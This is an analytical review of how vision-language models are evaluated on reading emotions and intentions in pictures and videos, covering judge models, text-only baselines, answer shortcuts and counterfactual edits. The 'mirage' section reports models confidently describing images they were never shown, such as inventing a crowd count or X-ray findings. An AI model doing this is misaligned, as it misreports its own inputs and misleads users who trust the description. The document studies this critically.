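How researchers read a model's answer can matter as much as how they ask for it. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. A model agreed with the experts either less or more than the experts agreed with each other, depending on how the researchers read its answer. A written list of emotions doesn't show how close the model came to naming others. For one face, for example, the model's probability of answering "yes" to "elation" was higher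 than for 84% of the pictures.

### Judge models

Having people check whether a description contains an inference is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a judge model, a language model that scores another model's free-text answers. On CogBench, GPT-4 scored each description by marking every annotated inference as present or absent.

Song, Wu and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts against manual scoring for 20 pictures, and 83.3% matched. The best automatic method that didn't use a GPT model reached 71.4%, and a simple measure of word overlap reached 65.6%. The published scores suggest that GPT-4 more often overlooked an inference than credited a missing one, so GPT-4o's 43% may be slightly too low. One weak model got only 2% for the next moment, which would hardly be possible if GPT-4 often credited missing inferences. The annotators' own descriptions, which were supposed to contain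 every inference, got 93% rather than 100%.

A matching rate like 83.3% is hard to interpret by itself. If 70% of the inferences were missing from the descriptions, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 70% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of text conversations, one judge model matched 82% of human labels, with a kappa of 0.67. Chance agreement was therefore about 46%, since (0.82 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.67. A second judge did almost equally well, and both did worst on the question that the human annotators agreed on least. Two judges may therefore agree with each other and still both be unreliable on the hardest cases.

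Instructions to a judge can also bias its scores. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, three judge models scored descriptions of the moving triangles. The original prompt described what each clip was about, as in the earlier study with human raters. It also gave an expected score based on the human average, such as 4 to 5 for intention. The researchers planned to compare the models' scores with that same average, so the comparison was partly circular.

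After an audit found the problem, the researchers removed the expected scores and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. On the clips about minds, the average intention score fell from 2.46 to 2.31, and the models' distance from typical adults grew from 1.98 to 2.13. The conclusions stayed the same, because the error had made the models look more like typical adults than they were. The same error could have produced the main result of a study that found models to be human-like.

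The researchers also checked whether judges favoured models from their own company. The median intention scores did not change when they left out the 60 combinations of judge, model and clip, out of 324, in which the judge and model came from the same company. This is reassuring, but a small bias could easily leave a median of whole-number scores unchanged.

Before the main experiment, the three judges scored 14 published examples with known human scores, and each judge came within half a point of the human score every time. However, nine of those examples came from the appendix that contains the scoring guide, so they were probably easier to score than a model's rambling description. Nobody compared the judges with human raters on the models' descriptions.

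### Pictures with no right answer

The Thematic Apperception Test, which psychologists have used since the 1930s, deliberately uses ambiguous social scenes, the kind of picture most test builders discard. People look at a scene, such as a figure huddled on the floor near a gun, and make up a story about what led to it, what the characters think and feel, and how it ends. No story is right or wrong. Psychologists look at what the story might reveal about the person telling it.

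In *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) gave seven of the test's pictures to 15 models, and each model wrote 63 stories. Judge models then rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight scales that psychologists use for this test. Among other things, the scales measure how well a story explains people's behaviour, how complex its characters are, and how it deals with aggression.

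To check the judges, the researchers used 90 stories that trained experts had already rated. The four judges they selected differed from the experts' ratings by about 0.6 points on average, and their ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.60 to 0.68. When the judges rated the same stories again, their new ratings correlated with their earlier ones at 0.81 to 0.89. They were therefore more consistent with themselves than with the experts, and averaging their repeated ratings would not remove a shared bias.

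The models scored highest for explaining social behaviour, for complex characters and for a coherent sense of self, with averages above 6. They scored lowest on aggression, self-esteem and moral concerns, at 4.9 to 5.5. Dzega and colleagues suggest that training to be inoffensive may lead models to avoid conflict in their stories, but acknowledge that the models may just be worse at writing about conflict. The researchers also had to drop two of the expert-rated stories, about physical intimacy and possible violence, because some candidate judges refused to rate them.

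All four judges were also among the 15 storytellers. One judge, GPT-5, received the highest average score, 6.7, but two others, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received only 5.8 and 5.6, so there is no clear sign that judges simply favoured themselves.

A high score on these scales means that a model can write a rich and psychologically mature story. The test has no correct answers, so it is a poor measure of how accurately a model reads a picture, but it can show which interpretations the model tends to prefer.

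### Scoring the reasoning steps

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason, so Mathur and colleagues score its reasoning too. Their benchmark has 1,486 four-option questions about 272 one-minute videos. For each question, a person wrote the steps that lead to the answer, 5,777 steps in all. One step might be that a woman steps back with her mouth wide open, and the next that she is surprised. Each step has labels for the kind of evidence it uses (images, spoken words or tone of voice) and for whether it draws on outside knowledge.

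The models also write out their steps, and a program turns every step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the human step closest in meaning to each of the model's steps and averages the similarities:

$$S_{\text{step}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j \, \text{sim}(e_i, h_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is one of the model's $n$ steps, $h_j$ is a human step, and sim is their similarity, with a maximum of 1. If a model writes two steps whose best matches have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, it scores 0.5. If it leaves out the second step, it scores 0.8, so a model can score higher by writing less.

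Another measure compares the order in which the person and the model used evidence. Suppose the person used visual evidence, then outside knowledge, then speech, and the model used visual evidence, then speech. Inserting one step makes the two sequences the same. The program divides that one insertion by the five steps in the two sequences combined and subtracts the result from 1, which gives 0.8.

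Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 74.4% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 71.0%, while people averaged 85.3%. The kappa between human annotators was 0.60, so people often disagreed. No model's reasoning steps scored above 0.5 for similarity to a person's. Mathur and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is far from human reasoning, but they compare each model with only one person's explanation. Two people can reach the same answer from different clues, one from a smile and the other from a joke. It is hard to say whether 0.5 is low without knowing how similar two people's explanations would be. The people who wrote the steps also knew the correct answer beforehand, so some of their explanations may be justifications after the fact.

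The automatic measures can also credit a model for evidence it never had. LongVA, which can't process sound, cited a woman's "tone suggesting frustration" after describing her as looking dissatisfied. The measure for vocal evidence counts steps with that label even if the model processed no sound.

Video-ChatGPT is the clearest example of how step similarity can be misleading. It had the highest step similarity of any model in most of the tests but answered far fewer questions correctly than the leading models. Trained annotators also read a sample of the explanations without knowing which model had written them, and they rated Video-ChatGPT and one other model lowest.

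## Answering without looking at the picture

A test item might show a boy and ask how he feels as he opens a birthday present, with the options "excited", "jealous", "ashamed" and "frightened". Most people would choose "excited" without seeing the picture, and they would usually be right. If a model does the same, its score reflects learned associations with birthdays rather than an ability to read the boy's face.

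Researchers check for this with a text-only baseline. They give the model the question and the options without the picture, and measure how far it still beats chance. Some of the remaining clues depend on knowledge of the world, as with birthdays. Others are accidents of how people wrote the test, such as correct answers that tend to be longer than the distractors. Either kind can act as a shortcut, a pattern that leads to the right answer without the inference the test is meant to measure.

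### What the words give away in VCR

*From Recognition to Cognition* trained BERT, a language model from Google, on VCR's questions without the pictures. It compared BERT with R2C, the paper's own system, which combined BERT's representations of the words with the picture. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on the test set.

| | Answer | Rationale | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.2 |
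| BERT, options only | 27.7 | 26.2 | 7.3 |
| BERT, question and options | 53.9 | 64.5 | 35.0 |
| R2C, with the picture | 65.1 | 67.3 | 44.0 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 85.0 |

BERT barely beat guessing on VCR when given only the answer options, but its accuracy nearly doubled when it was also given the question. VCR uses adversarial matching, which reuses correct answers to other questions as wrong options. Accuracy rose because a model can still use how well each option fits the question as a clue.

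These clues were even stronger for rationales, where including the picture raised the score by less than three points. The researchers suggest this is a side effect of making the four rationales very different from one another, because one often justifies the given answer better than the rest. A score of 67.3% on rationales is therefore weak evidence that a system used the picture.

Some of BERT's success came from training on the test's own questions. It got 53.8% of the answers right on the validation set after training on 212,923 questions, but only 39.9% after training on 9,848. A text-only baseline therefore partly measures how well the model has learned the test. Skill with language also mattered a great deal. Four older systems built to answer questions about pictures scored between 40.5% and 46.2% on answers, below the 53.8% that BERT reached without the pictures.

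### Matching people and words

VCR refers to people by tags such as "person1", which makes one shortcut easy to measure. Ye and Kovashka (2021), in *A Case Study of the Shortcut Effects in Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, found that in 67.8% of items, the correct answer shares the most person tags with the question. For example, one item asks what person1 thinks of person2's dress:

| Option | Tags shared with the question | Mentions the dress |
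|---|---|---|
| Person1 thinks person2 looks stunning in it (correct) | 2 | Yes |
| She does not approve | 0 | No |
| Person2 is a girl, and girls like makeup | 1 | No |
| Person1 is annoyed that person2 is following her in the store | 2 | No |

A model can find the answer by counting the words each option shares with the question, without using person1's appearance or inferring person1's thoughts. But if it counts only tags, the correct answer ties with the last option, and the word "dress" is needed to break the tie. The 67.8% may include other ties, so a model that only counted tags could score lower.

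The overlap has two likely causes. First, as Ye and Kovashka point out, people tend to repeat the words of a question when they answer in a full sentence. Second, the program that adapted distractors to a new picture chose their tags partly at random, so many distractors are about somebody who isn't in the question.

To test how much models depended on tags, Ye and Kovashka replaced the tags in the correct answer with pronouns. In the distractors, they replaced pronouns and other people's tags with the tag from the question. In one item, the question was where person2 is going, and the correct answer was into the store. R2C originally got this right. After the changes, the correct answer began with "He", while a distractor about person1 going to the bathroom was now about person2, and R2C chose that distractor.

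Across 16,154 questions about one person, the swap lowered the accuracy of four systems by an average of about 5 points on answers and 6 on rationales. On 3,657 questions about groups, the drops were only about 2 points and 1 point. People writing about a group usually say "they" instead of listing everyone, so tags were already a weaker clue in those questions.

These drops are real but fairly small. The four systems still answered between 58.5% and 66.1% of the one-person questions correctly, so they can't have been relying mainly on tags. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar style of the new options. The swap also creates its own shortcut, because the correct answer now tends to have a pronoun where the distractors have tags. When Ye and Kovashka trained one system on swapped items, its accuracy on the swapped one-person questions rose from 63.3% to 78.8%.

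They also hid a single word in each option, choosing the word whose absence would most disrupt a model's predictions. Accuracy on answers fell by 14 to 32 points, even though the hidden word was often a person tag or a pronoun and sometimes just a full stop. In the reverse experiment, R2C was given only three words of each option and did slightly better than with the full text (65.9% against 63.8%). But the program used the answer key to choose those three words, so its choices may have given the answer away.

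Questions and correct answers share other words besides tags. In *Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, Zou, Jia and Bao (2025) removed every item whose question shared a word with its correct answer, applied a similar rule to the rationales, and evened out how often common words appeared in the answers. This left 1,045 of more than 26,000 validation questions. R2C got only 30.3% right, little better than guessing. However, it had trained on just 10,000 questions for this experiment, and BERT's results show how much a smaller training set alone can lower accuracy.

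### Pleasant answers in Social-IQ

The answer options alone revealed a lot about which answers were right in Social-IQ, a test of how people feel and behave in short videos, but almost nothing in VCR. Each Social-IQ item has a video, a question and one proposed answer, and the model decides whether the answer is right. Always choosing whichever of "right" or "wrong" is more common scores 57.1%.

In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) reran the test's original baseline system and got 64.84%. They then trained a classifier on the proposed answers alone. It scored 68.65%, almost four points higher than the baseline, which also received the video and the question.

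The cause was that correct answers tended to be positive ("The boy feels excited"), while wrong ones tended to contain negative words such as "uncomfortable". An off-the-shelf program that rates whether text sounds positive or negative scored 66.7% on Social-IQ without any training on it. A model could therefore beat the original baseline by picking positive answers.

Gat and colleagues measured how much the baseline used the video by replacing it with the video from another item. They divided the drop in accuracy by the room for improvement over the more common verdict:

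$$\frac{64.84 - 63.79}{100 - 57.14} = \frac{1.05}{42.86} \approx 2.4\%$$

By this measure, the system hardly used the video. Swapping the proposed answers in the same way gave about 19%. But a low figure for the video could mean either that the test doesn't require it or that the system was too weak to learn anything from it.

Still-image tests can have the same bias. The correct answers in CulturalToM-VQA tend to be pleasant. Withholding the pictures would be a simple way to measure how much this helps a model.

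### The mirage score

More capable models can often answer without the picture even if they have had no special training on the test. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models about pictures without supplying them, and the models often answered without mentioning that the pictures were missing. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd, for example, Gemini 3 Pro replied that there were ninety-eight people in the image. The researchers call such an answer a mirage. Every model they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described missing pictures more than 60% of the time on average.

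They then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the pictures or videos, and calculated a mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without pictures}}{\text{accuracy with pictures}}$$

MMMU-Pro, for example, has 1,730 four-option questions from 30 academic subjects. GPT-5.1 got 47.9% of them (829) right without the pictures and 76.0% right with them, so its mirage score is 47.9 / 76.0 = 0.63. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the models' mirage scores were between 0.7 and 0.8.

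It would be a mistake to conclude that GPT-5.1 could do 63% of the work without the pictures, because random guessing would already score 25%. A model that had no idea of the answer without the picture, but got 76% right with it, would have a mirage score of 25 / 76 = 0.33. On a yes-or-no test, the same model's mirage score would be 0.66, higher than GPT-5.1's, even though it depended entirely on the pictures. Subtracting the chance rate from both accuracies solves this:

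$$\frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} = \frac{22.9}{51.0} = 0.45$$

This correction also weakens one of the study's main claims. Asadi and colleagues report that for every model and benchmark, accuracy without pictures was greater than the accuracy that pictures added. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 47.9 points on MMMU-Pro without pictures and gained 28.1 with them. But guessing would account for 25 of the 47.9 points, and the remaining 22.9 are fewer than the pictures added.

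Even so, 0.45 is high for a benchmark whose creators tried to remove questions that text-only models could answer. Their filter relied on the models of the time, and newer models have more background knowledge and may have been trained on the published questions. The same calculation for VCR, with BERT's score in the numerator and R2C's in the denominator, gives 0.72 for answers and 0.93 for rationales. These figures are rougher because they compare two different systems.

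Training on a benchmark's own questions can make a text-only model even stronger. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same benchmark, it did better than all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that described what the missing X-rays showed, and some were indistinguishable from the official ones, so a convincing description of an image does not prove that a model saw it.

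Three of the six benchmarks covered medical images, two covered academic subjects, and one covered general questions about videos. None tested theory of mind, so we can't assume their scores apply to questions about people's feelings or intentions, especially since results vary so much even between exam-style tests. On *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without the pictures, which is a mirage score of 0.45 before correcting for chance.

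### Why models did better when nobody mentioned the missing picture

Researchers often look for shortcuts by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the picture out without mentioning it. GPT-5.1 did better overall on all three benchmarks they tried when the prompt didn't mention the missing picture. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy without the mention was higher in 23 of the 30 subjects and lower in five.

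They suggest that a model asked to guess becomes cautious and relies on obvious clues, such as implausible options, while a model that behaves as though it has the picture describes a scene that would fit the question and draws on further associations. Suppose an item asks why the woman is looking at the empty chair. A model asked to guess might compare how plausible the four options are, while a model that hasn't been told the picture is missing might describe a widow at a dinner table and choose "she misses her husband". If the test's pictures tend to show scenes like this, the invented scene will often lead to the right answer.

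A simpler explanation is also possible. A prompt with no added instruction is the same as the normal test prompt, so the model may more easily recall questions and answers from its training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference.

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for evidence inside smaller open models. They propose that some mirages come from the text alone, while in others the model forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there. To measure how much the text helped, they compared a model's probability of giving the right answer when prompted with the question and when prompted only with "What is the answer?" The question raised that probability on MMMU-Pro but slightly lowered it on a set of radiology questions. The model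 still answered many of the radiology questions as though it had seen the scan, which they take as a sign that it was relying on an imagined one.

If they are right, rewriting the questions and options would fix only the first problem. But their evidence is correlational, and they present the distinction as a hypothesis. Their most accurate method detected mirages with up to 98% accuracy by looking at how the model's internal signals changed when the picture was added. That result is less impressive than it seems, because they had defined a mirage partly by how little the picture changed the model's answer.

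Test builders can best measure a text-only baseline by keeping the normal prompt and removing the picture. Substituting another picture tests something different. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) tests models on possessive words, whose correct use depends on who is speaking. GPT-4o scored 70% with no picture, 63% with a blank one and 27% with an unrelated one. The unrelated picture probably misled the model, so the 27% greatly understates how well it could do from the text alone. A very low text-only score can also be uninformative. One small model scored exactly 0% on the same task without a picture, which suggests that it failed to give a usable answer.

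### Filtering out compromised questions

Asadi and colleagues also propose a way to repair existing benchmarks, called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark without the pictures.
2. Remove each question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the benchmark's questions and remove those it gets right as well.
4. Test the models on the remaining questions with the pictures.

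They tried this on three benchmarks with three models, without the optional step. The last three columns show accuracy before and after the filter.

| | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 81.0 → 72.8 | 68.0 → 68.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 | 65.9 → 39.1 |
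| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 68.8 → 23.2 | 63.5 → 22.1 |

The filter removed about three quarters of the questions each time, but it would remove many questions even from a perfect test. Suppose no question has a shortcut, and all three models guess independently among four options when they don't have the pictures. Each model would miss a question 75% of the time, and all three would miss it 0.75³ = 42% of the time. The filter would remove the other 58%, even though they all require the picture.

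Roughly 45% of the questions that the filter removed from MMMU-Pro may have been removed only because a model guessed correctly. This estimate assumes that each question either has a shortcut, in which case the filter always removes it, or has none, in which case all three models can only guess. Since 42.2% of the guessed questions survive and 428 questions survived, the models must have guessed on about 428 / 0.422 = 1,014 questions. The filter therefore removed the other 716 questions, which had shortcuts, and 1,014 − 428 = 586 questions that had none. The true share may be lower, since models with similar training probably make similar guesses, and three models that guess alike remove fewer questions by luck.

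The accuracies after filtering are also hard to interpret, because the surviving questions are exactly those that every model got wrong without the pictures. A model that ignored the pictures and repeated its first answers would score 0% on them, whereas random guessing among MicroVQA's five options would score about 20%. A model can therefore score below 20%, as GPT-5.1 did with 15.4%, even if the pictures give it some real help. Asadi and colleagues rightly warn against treating these scores as absolute, and recommend using them only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

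Asking each question several times would reduce the number removed because a model guessed correctly. If researchers shuffled four options and asked four times, a model that guessed afresh each time would get all four right for only about 1 in 256 questions. Three such models would remove about 1% of sound questions, compared with 58% when each model gets one attempt. This matters more for theory of mind than for academic subjects because theory-of-mind tests are often small. IntentBench has 100 pictures with one four-option question each, so a single pass with three guessing models would be expected to remove 58 questions even if none had a shortcut.

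### Tests that hold up better

Shortcuts in the text are avoidable, even when the questions are about feelings, intentions and relationships. Kong, Zu and colleagues (2025), in *SIV-Bench*, built a test with 2,792 videos of people interacting and 5,455 five-option questions. They gave five models only the questions and options:

| | Text only | With video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 61.7% |
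| GPT-4o | 23% | 58.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 25% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA-Video | 21% | 41.1% |

Without correcting for chance, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mirage score would be 24 / 61.7 = 0.39, which makes a test that works well look bad. Subtracting the 20% chance rate from both numbers gives 4 / 41.7, or about 0.10. The models that did best with video had no consistent lead without it, so their advantage came from something in the videos.

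The way Kong and colleagues made the questions probably helped. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a large pool of questions and answers, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the distractors. The researchers discarded every question that three models all answered correctly with the video. This would have removed many questions with obvious clues in the text, but also questions that were easy because the video was clear, so the test is harder than a random sample of social scenes. Human annotators then checked the remaining questions and wrote 2,359 new ones. Correct answers and distractors from different sources can differ in style, but a final edit made the options more similar in length and wording. The text-only scores suggest that this removed most of the difference.

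The text still seems to contain a few clues to the answers. Four of the five models scored above 21%, which random guessing would rarely do with this many questions. All five also answered the same 38 or so questions correctly (0.7% of the total), while independent guessing would produce about two such questions. Some of the 38 may be coincidences, since models with similar habits will sometimes choose the same option and happen to be right.

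Results for still-image tests are more scattered. Guo and colleagues' free-answer questions were nearly impossible to answer without the pictures, but very few of their still-image items concern theory of mind.

At the other extreme, removing the picture from GroupToM-Bench hardly lowered anyone's score. People lost more points than the models did (Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 0.5), which Tang and colleagues take as proof that people actively use visual cues, whereas the models rely on the text. But as a share of their starting scores, people lost only slightly more than GPT-4o, about 4% compared with 3%.

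People also still averaged about 86% from the transcripts alone. The transcripts contain most of what anyone needs to know about the group, so a high text-only score is not evidence of a shortcut here. The same is true of the illustrated stories in CoMMET whose text is complete without the pictures. These can be good tests of reasoning about minds, but they reveal little about whether a model can infer mental states from a picture.

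*MultivationBench* (2026) tests models on characters' motivations in picture stories, giving them text and pictures together or only one of the two. Models did better with both in 28 of 32 comparisons and with text alone in three. The other was inconclusive. Unlike a usual text-only baseline, the text-only version included captions describing the pictures, which could give models visual evidence. The result is still encouraging because it suggests that most of the models got something from the pictures that the captions had left out.

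## Right answers reached from the wrong visual cues

Suppose a test shows a bride at her wedding reception and asks how she feels, with the options "happy", "anxious", "bored" and "angry". The question doesn't mention a wedding, so a model can do little better than guess without the picture, and the item will pass a text-only check. With the picture, the model can answer "happy" because of the white dress, and it will usually be right. But it might give the same answer about a bride who is staring at the door with a clenched jaw.

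A wedding dress is reasonable evidence of happiness, since most brides probably are happy at their receptions. It becomes a shortcut if the model's answer stays the same when the evidence that settles the question changes. A setting, a person's gender or a stock expression such as a smile can mislead a model in the same way. To find out which cues a model depends on, researchers have to hide or change parts of the picture or examine the model's internal signals.

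### Thirty pictures and three questions

Wen, Mainali and Sen (2025), in *How Well Can Vision-Language Models Understand Humans' Intention?*, collected 30 stock photographs of different scenarios, leaving out any with ambiguous cues. For each photograph, they asked models what each person intended, felt or believed, which visual cues showed it, and what might happen next.

Each of the three researchers wrote reference answers for ten pictures, and an outside evaluator checked all 30. A reply earned 1 point if its keywords matched the reference answer, 0.5 if it was partly correct and 0 otherwise. The table shows the totals out of 30.

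| | Intention | Visual cues | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5 | 27 | 27.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |
| LLaVA-7B | 7.5 | 8.5 | 7 |

None of the four models recognised that someone meant to cheat in an exam. They described the person as "focused" or "multitasking", which would fit most people taking an exam. According to the abstract, models often struggle with bullying too, but the GPT models recognised it, while DeepSeek called it an "amusing interaction". DeepSeek also tended to treat a direct gaze as engagement and an averted gaze as lack of interest, which gives the wrong answer when someone looks away out of shame rather than boredom.

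Some replies named the right intention but the wrong cue. In one case, GPT-4o-mini mistook a purse for a camera but correctly identified what the person was doing. The paper gives only total scores, but under its rules this reply would earn 1 point for intention and 0.5 for visual cues. DeepSeek correctly inferred the intentions of firefighters and police officers without recognising their professions from their uniforms.

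These cases show that a model can give a right answer with a wrong explanation. They don't show that the answer depended on the mistake, because GPT-4o-mini might have given the same answer about a person with a purse. The totals don't show whether it did either, because DeepSeek's 17 points for intention and 16.5 for cues may have come from largely the same pictures or from many different ones.

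Thirty pictures are also too few for precise scores. If we treat 27 out of 30 as a simple pass rate, the true rate could plausibly be from about 74% to 97%. The half-point difference between the two GPT models on intention is too small to show that either is better, and the finding about cheating probably rests on a single photograph. All four models are now old, so the test's examples are more useful than its scores.

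### Guessing near the players

Wrong cues are easier to measure in Spot the Ball, where the players' gaze and posture are clues to the missing ball's location. Balamurugan and colleagues tested four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. None chose a correct cell more than 17% of the time in any sport, which is better than random guessing but worse than people.

About 90% of the models' guesses were near a player, compared with 65% to 75% of people's guesses and 52% of the real balls. Guessing near a player uses the picture and will sometimes be right, but it doesn't require working out where anyone is looking. It works badly in volleyball, where the ball is often in the air. The models missed by an average of 143 to 173 pixels in that sport, compared with 72 for people.

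The researchers also say that models rely on guessing near the centre of the picture. But their figures show that people favoured the centre even more, so this habit doesn't explain why the models did worse.

Telling the models to use pose and gaze changed their average miss by less than 16 pixels in either direction. When the models first had to describe the players' positions, poses and gazes, two of the models missed by about 100 pixels more in volleyball. The models may have misread the cues or failed to combine them, and the experiment doesn't show which.

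### Covering the face

Hiding part of a picture tests whether a model depends on that part. In *Anatomy of a Feeling*, Saim, Duong and colleagues (2025) used a face-detection program to cover the faces in two sets of everyday photographs, HECO and EMOTIC. The models had to label the most prominent person with one of six basic emotions or "neutral".

The researchers compared a simple prompt with their own prompt, ELENA, which asks the model to describe how the person's body expresses emotion. They report F1 scores, as in AICA-Bench, but here rare emotions count as much as common ones.

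| | Simple prompt, face visible | Simple prompt, face covered | ELENA, face visible | ELENA, face covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HECO, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6 | 16.9 | 34.5 | 31.5 |
| HECO, Llama-3.2-11B | 26.2 | 14.4 | 29.5 | 22.5 |
| HECO, Gemma-3-12B | 30.6 | 14.3 | 30.1 | 23.6 |
| EMOTIC, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.6 | 15.6 | 27.7 | 26.0 |
| EMOTIC, Llama-3.2-11B | 23.3 | 17.1 | 21.5 | 20.7 |
| EMOTIC, Gemma-3-12B | 26.5 | 17.2 | 28.0 | 24.8 |

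With the simple prompt, covering the face lowered the models' scores by 6 to 16 points. With ELENA, it lowered them by at most 7 points. The rest of the picture therefore contained useful evidence that the models often didn't use until a prompt directed them to the body.

A lower score when the face is covered isn't necessarily a fault, because the face is often the best evidence, and people would probably do worse without it too. The models also answered "neutral" more often when the face was covered, which may be sensible caution but loses points. The prompts for the covered pictures also included an instruction to disregard the covered area, so some of the change may come from the wording.

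With ELENA, the models also described different evidence. On HECO, parts of the head and face made up 41% of the body parts they mentioned when faces were visible and 5% when faces were covered. Arms, legs and hands rose from 17% to 50%. This is partly obedience, since the prompt had asked for body parts and told the models not to focus on the face. It would also be a mistake to treat these descriptions as a record of what the models saw. The third most common body part in the uncovered pictures was the heart, which no photograph shows. (The prompt asked for internal sensations as well as visible signs.)

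Saim and colleagues then mapped which parts of the picture received the most weight inside Llama-3.2-11B. With faces visible, much of the weight went to the face, especially the mouth. With faces covered, it either stayed on and around the mask or moved away without increasing on the body. They conclude that the model fails to adapt but that ELENA redirects its attention. But they made these maps with a plain question about the emotion rather than with ELENA, so the only evidence that ELENA redirects attention is its better scores and different wording.

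### Changing the person's gender

If a model calls a woman sad and a man in the same situation angry, it is using gender as a cue. People do this too. In a 1976 experiment, observers tended to describe the same infant's reaction as anger if they believed the infant was a boy and fear if they believed it was a girl.

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect using 1,000 written captions of EMOTIC photographs. The researchers made a male and a female version of each caption, changing only words such as "he" and "she". Six language models chose from 26 emotions for each version, and the researchers tested whether each model chose each emotion significantly more often for one gender.

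They report that most of the models were biased on at least one emotion, but their table shows this for only three of the six:

- GPT-4o-mini differed on doubt or confusion.
- Mistral differed on pleasure.
- Llama differed on anticipation and sensitivity.

That makes four significant results out of 155 tests, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. An unbiased model has a 74% chance (1 − 0.95²⁶) of at least one significant result in 26 independent tests. The main experiment is therefore not good evidence of gender bias.

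It isn't good evidence that the models were unbiased either, because the test compared only the totals for each emotion. If changing "woman" to "man" turns 100 answers from "sadness" to "anger" and another 100 from "anger" to "sadness", gender has changed 200 answers but the totals are the same. Comparing the answers for the two versions of each caption would reveal these changes.

Attempts to reduce the bias had mixed results. Giving Mistral two example captions that differed only in gender, with the same emotions for both, raised the number of significant differences from one to five. Training it on 100 other captions, each in both versions, left no significant differences. Because Mistral had only one to begin with, it's hard to say how much the training helped.

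This experiment is also weak evidence of how a model responds to pictures, because the models read only captions. Changing one word in a caption is easy, but changing a person's gender in a photograph can alter the face, hair, build and clothes at once. *CompoSET* (2026), a set of picture pairs that differ by a single edit, leaves out changes to gender, age and emotion because they couldn't be controlled cleanly.

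### Changing or removing the evidence

Researchers can also remove the thing a question is about. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), models often still confidently answered "yes" when asked about an object that was no longer in the picture, apparently because the rest of the scene suggested it should be there. Researchers could test theory of mind in a similar way by removing the neighbour's paper from the exam picture and checking whether a model still answers that the student is copying.

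An easier check is to ask a model to point to its evidence. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) separates three steps, which are finding the right visual evidence, relating it to other cues and rejecting misleading cues. Separating them helps to show where a mistake occurred, but a model can point to the right place even if it reached its answer in another way.

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* therefore tests the explanation itself. The method edits the picture to remove the cue cited in the model's explanation, then repeats the question. If the explanation for a man's anger was his clenched fist, the edit could open his hand. An unchanged answer would suggest that the fist mattered less than the explanation implied, unless the man still looked angry for other reasons. For that reason, the instructions don't require the answer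 to change after every edit.

The strictest image edit makes the original answer wrong and another option right, as in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*. That paper's editing prompt rules out any change that would leave two plausible answers or depend on details too small to see clearly. These rules are sensible, but they would exclude some of the best evidence about mental states, such as a slight shift in gaze.

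### Scoring two pictures together

A test could use two pictures of the same exam room that differ only in where a student is looking. In the first, her eyes are on her neighbour's paper, and in the second, they are on her own. The question is what she is trying to do, and the options are to copy an answer, work out an answer herself, get the teacher's attention or leave early. The right answer is "copy an answer" for the first picture and "work out an answer herself" for the second.

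The table shows the expected scores for four ways of answering, assuming that any mistakes or guesses on the two pictures are independent.

| | First picture | Second picture | Average | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among all four options | 25% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Always says she is working, because it is an exam | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Rules out the last two options, then guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
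| Uses her gaze correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 64% |

When both answers must be right, a model loses the half of the points it could get from the exam room alone, and guessing scores much lower. The stricter score also falls when a model uses the right cues but makes mistakes, as the last row shows, so researchers should compare it with its own chance rate of 6.25%, not with 25%.

Reporting the separate scores is also useful. *WorldFact-Bench* (2026) does this for systems that judge whether a picture is real or edited. One detector called both pictures "real" in 89.4% of pairs, so it was right about at least 89.4% of the originals but right about both pictures in at most 10.6% of pairs.

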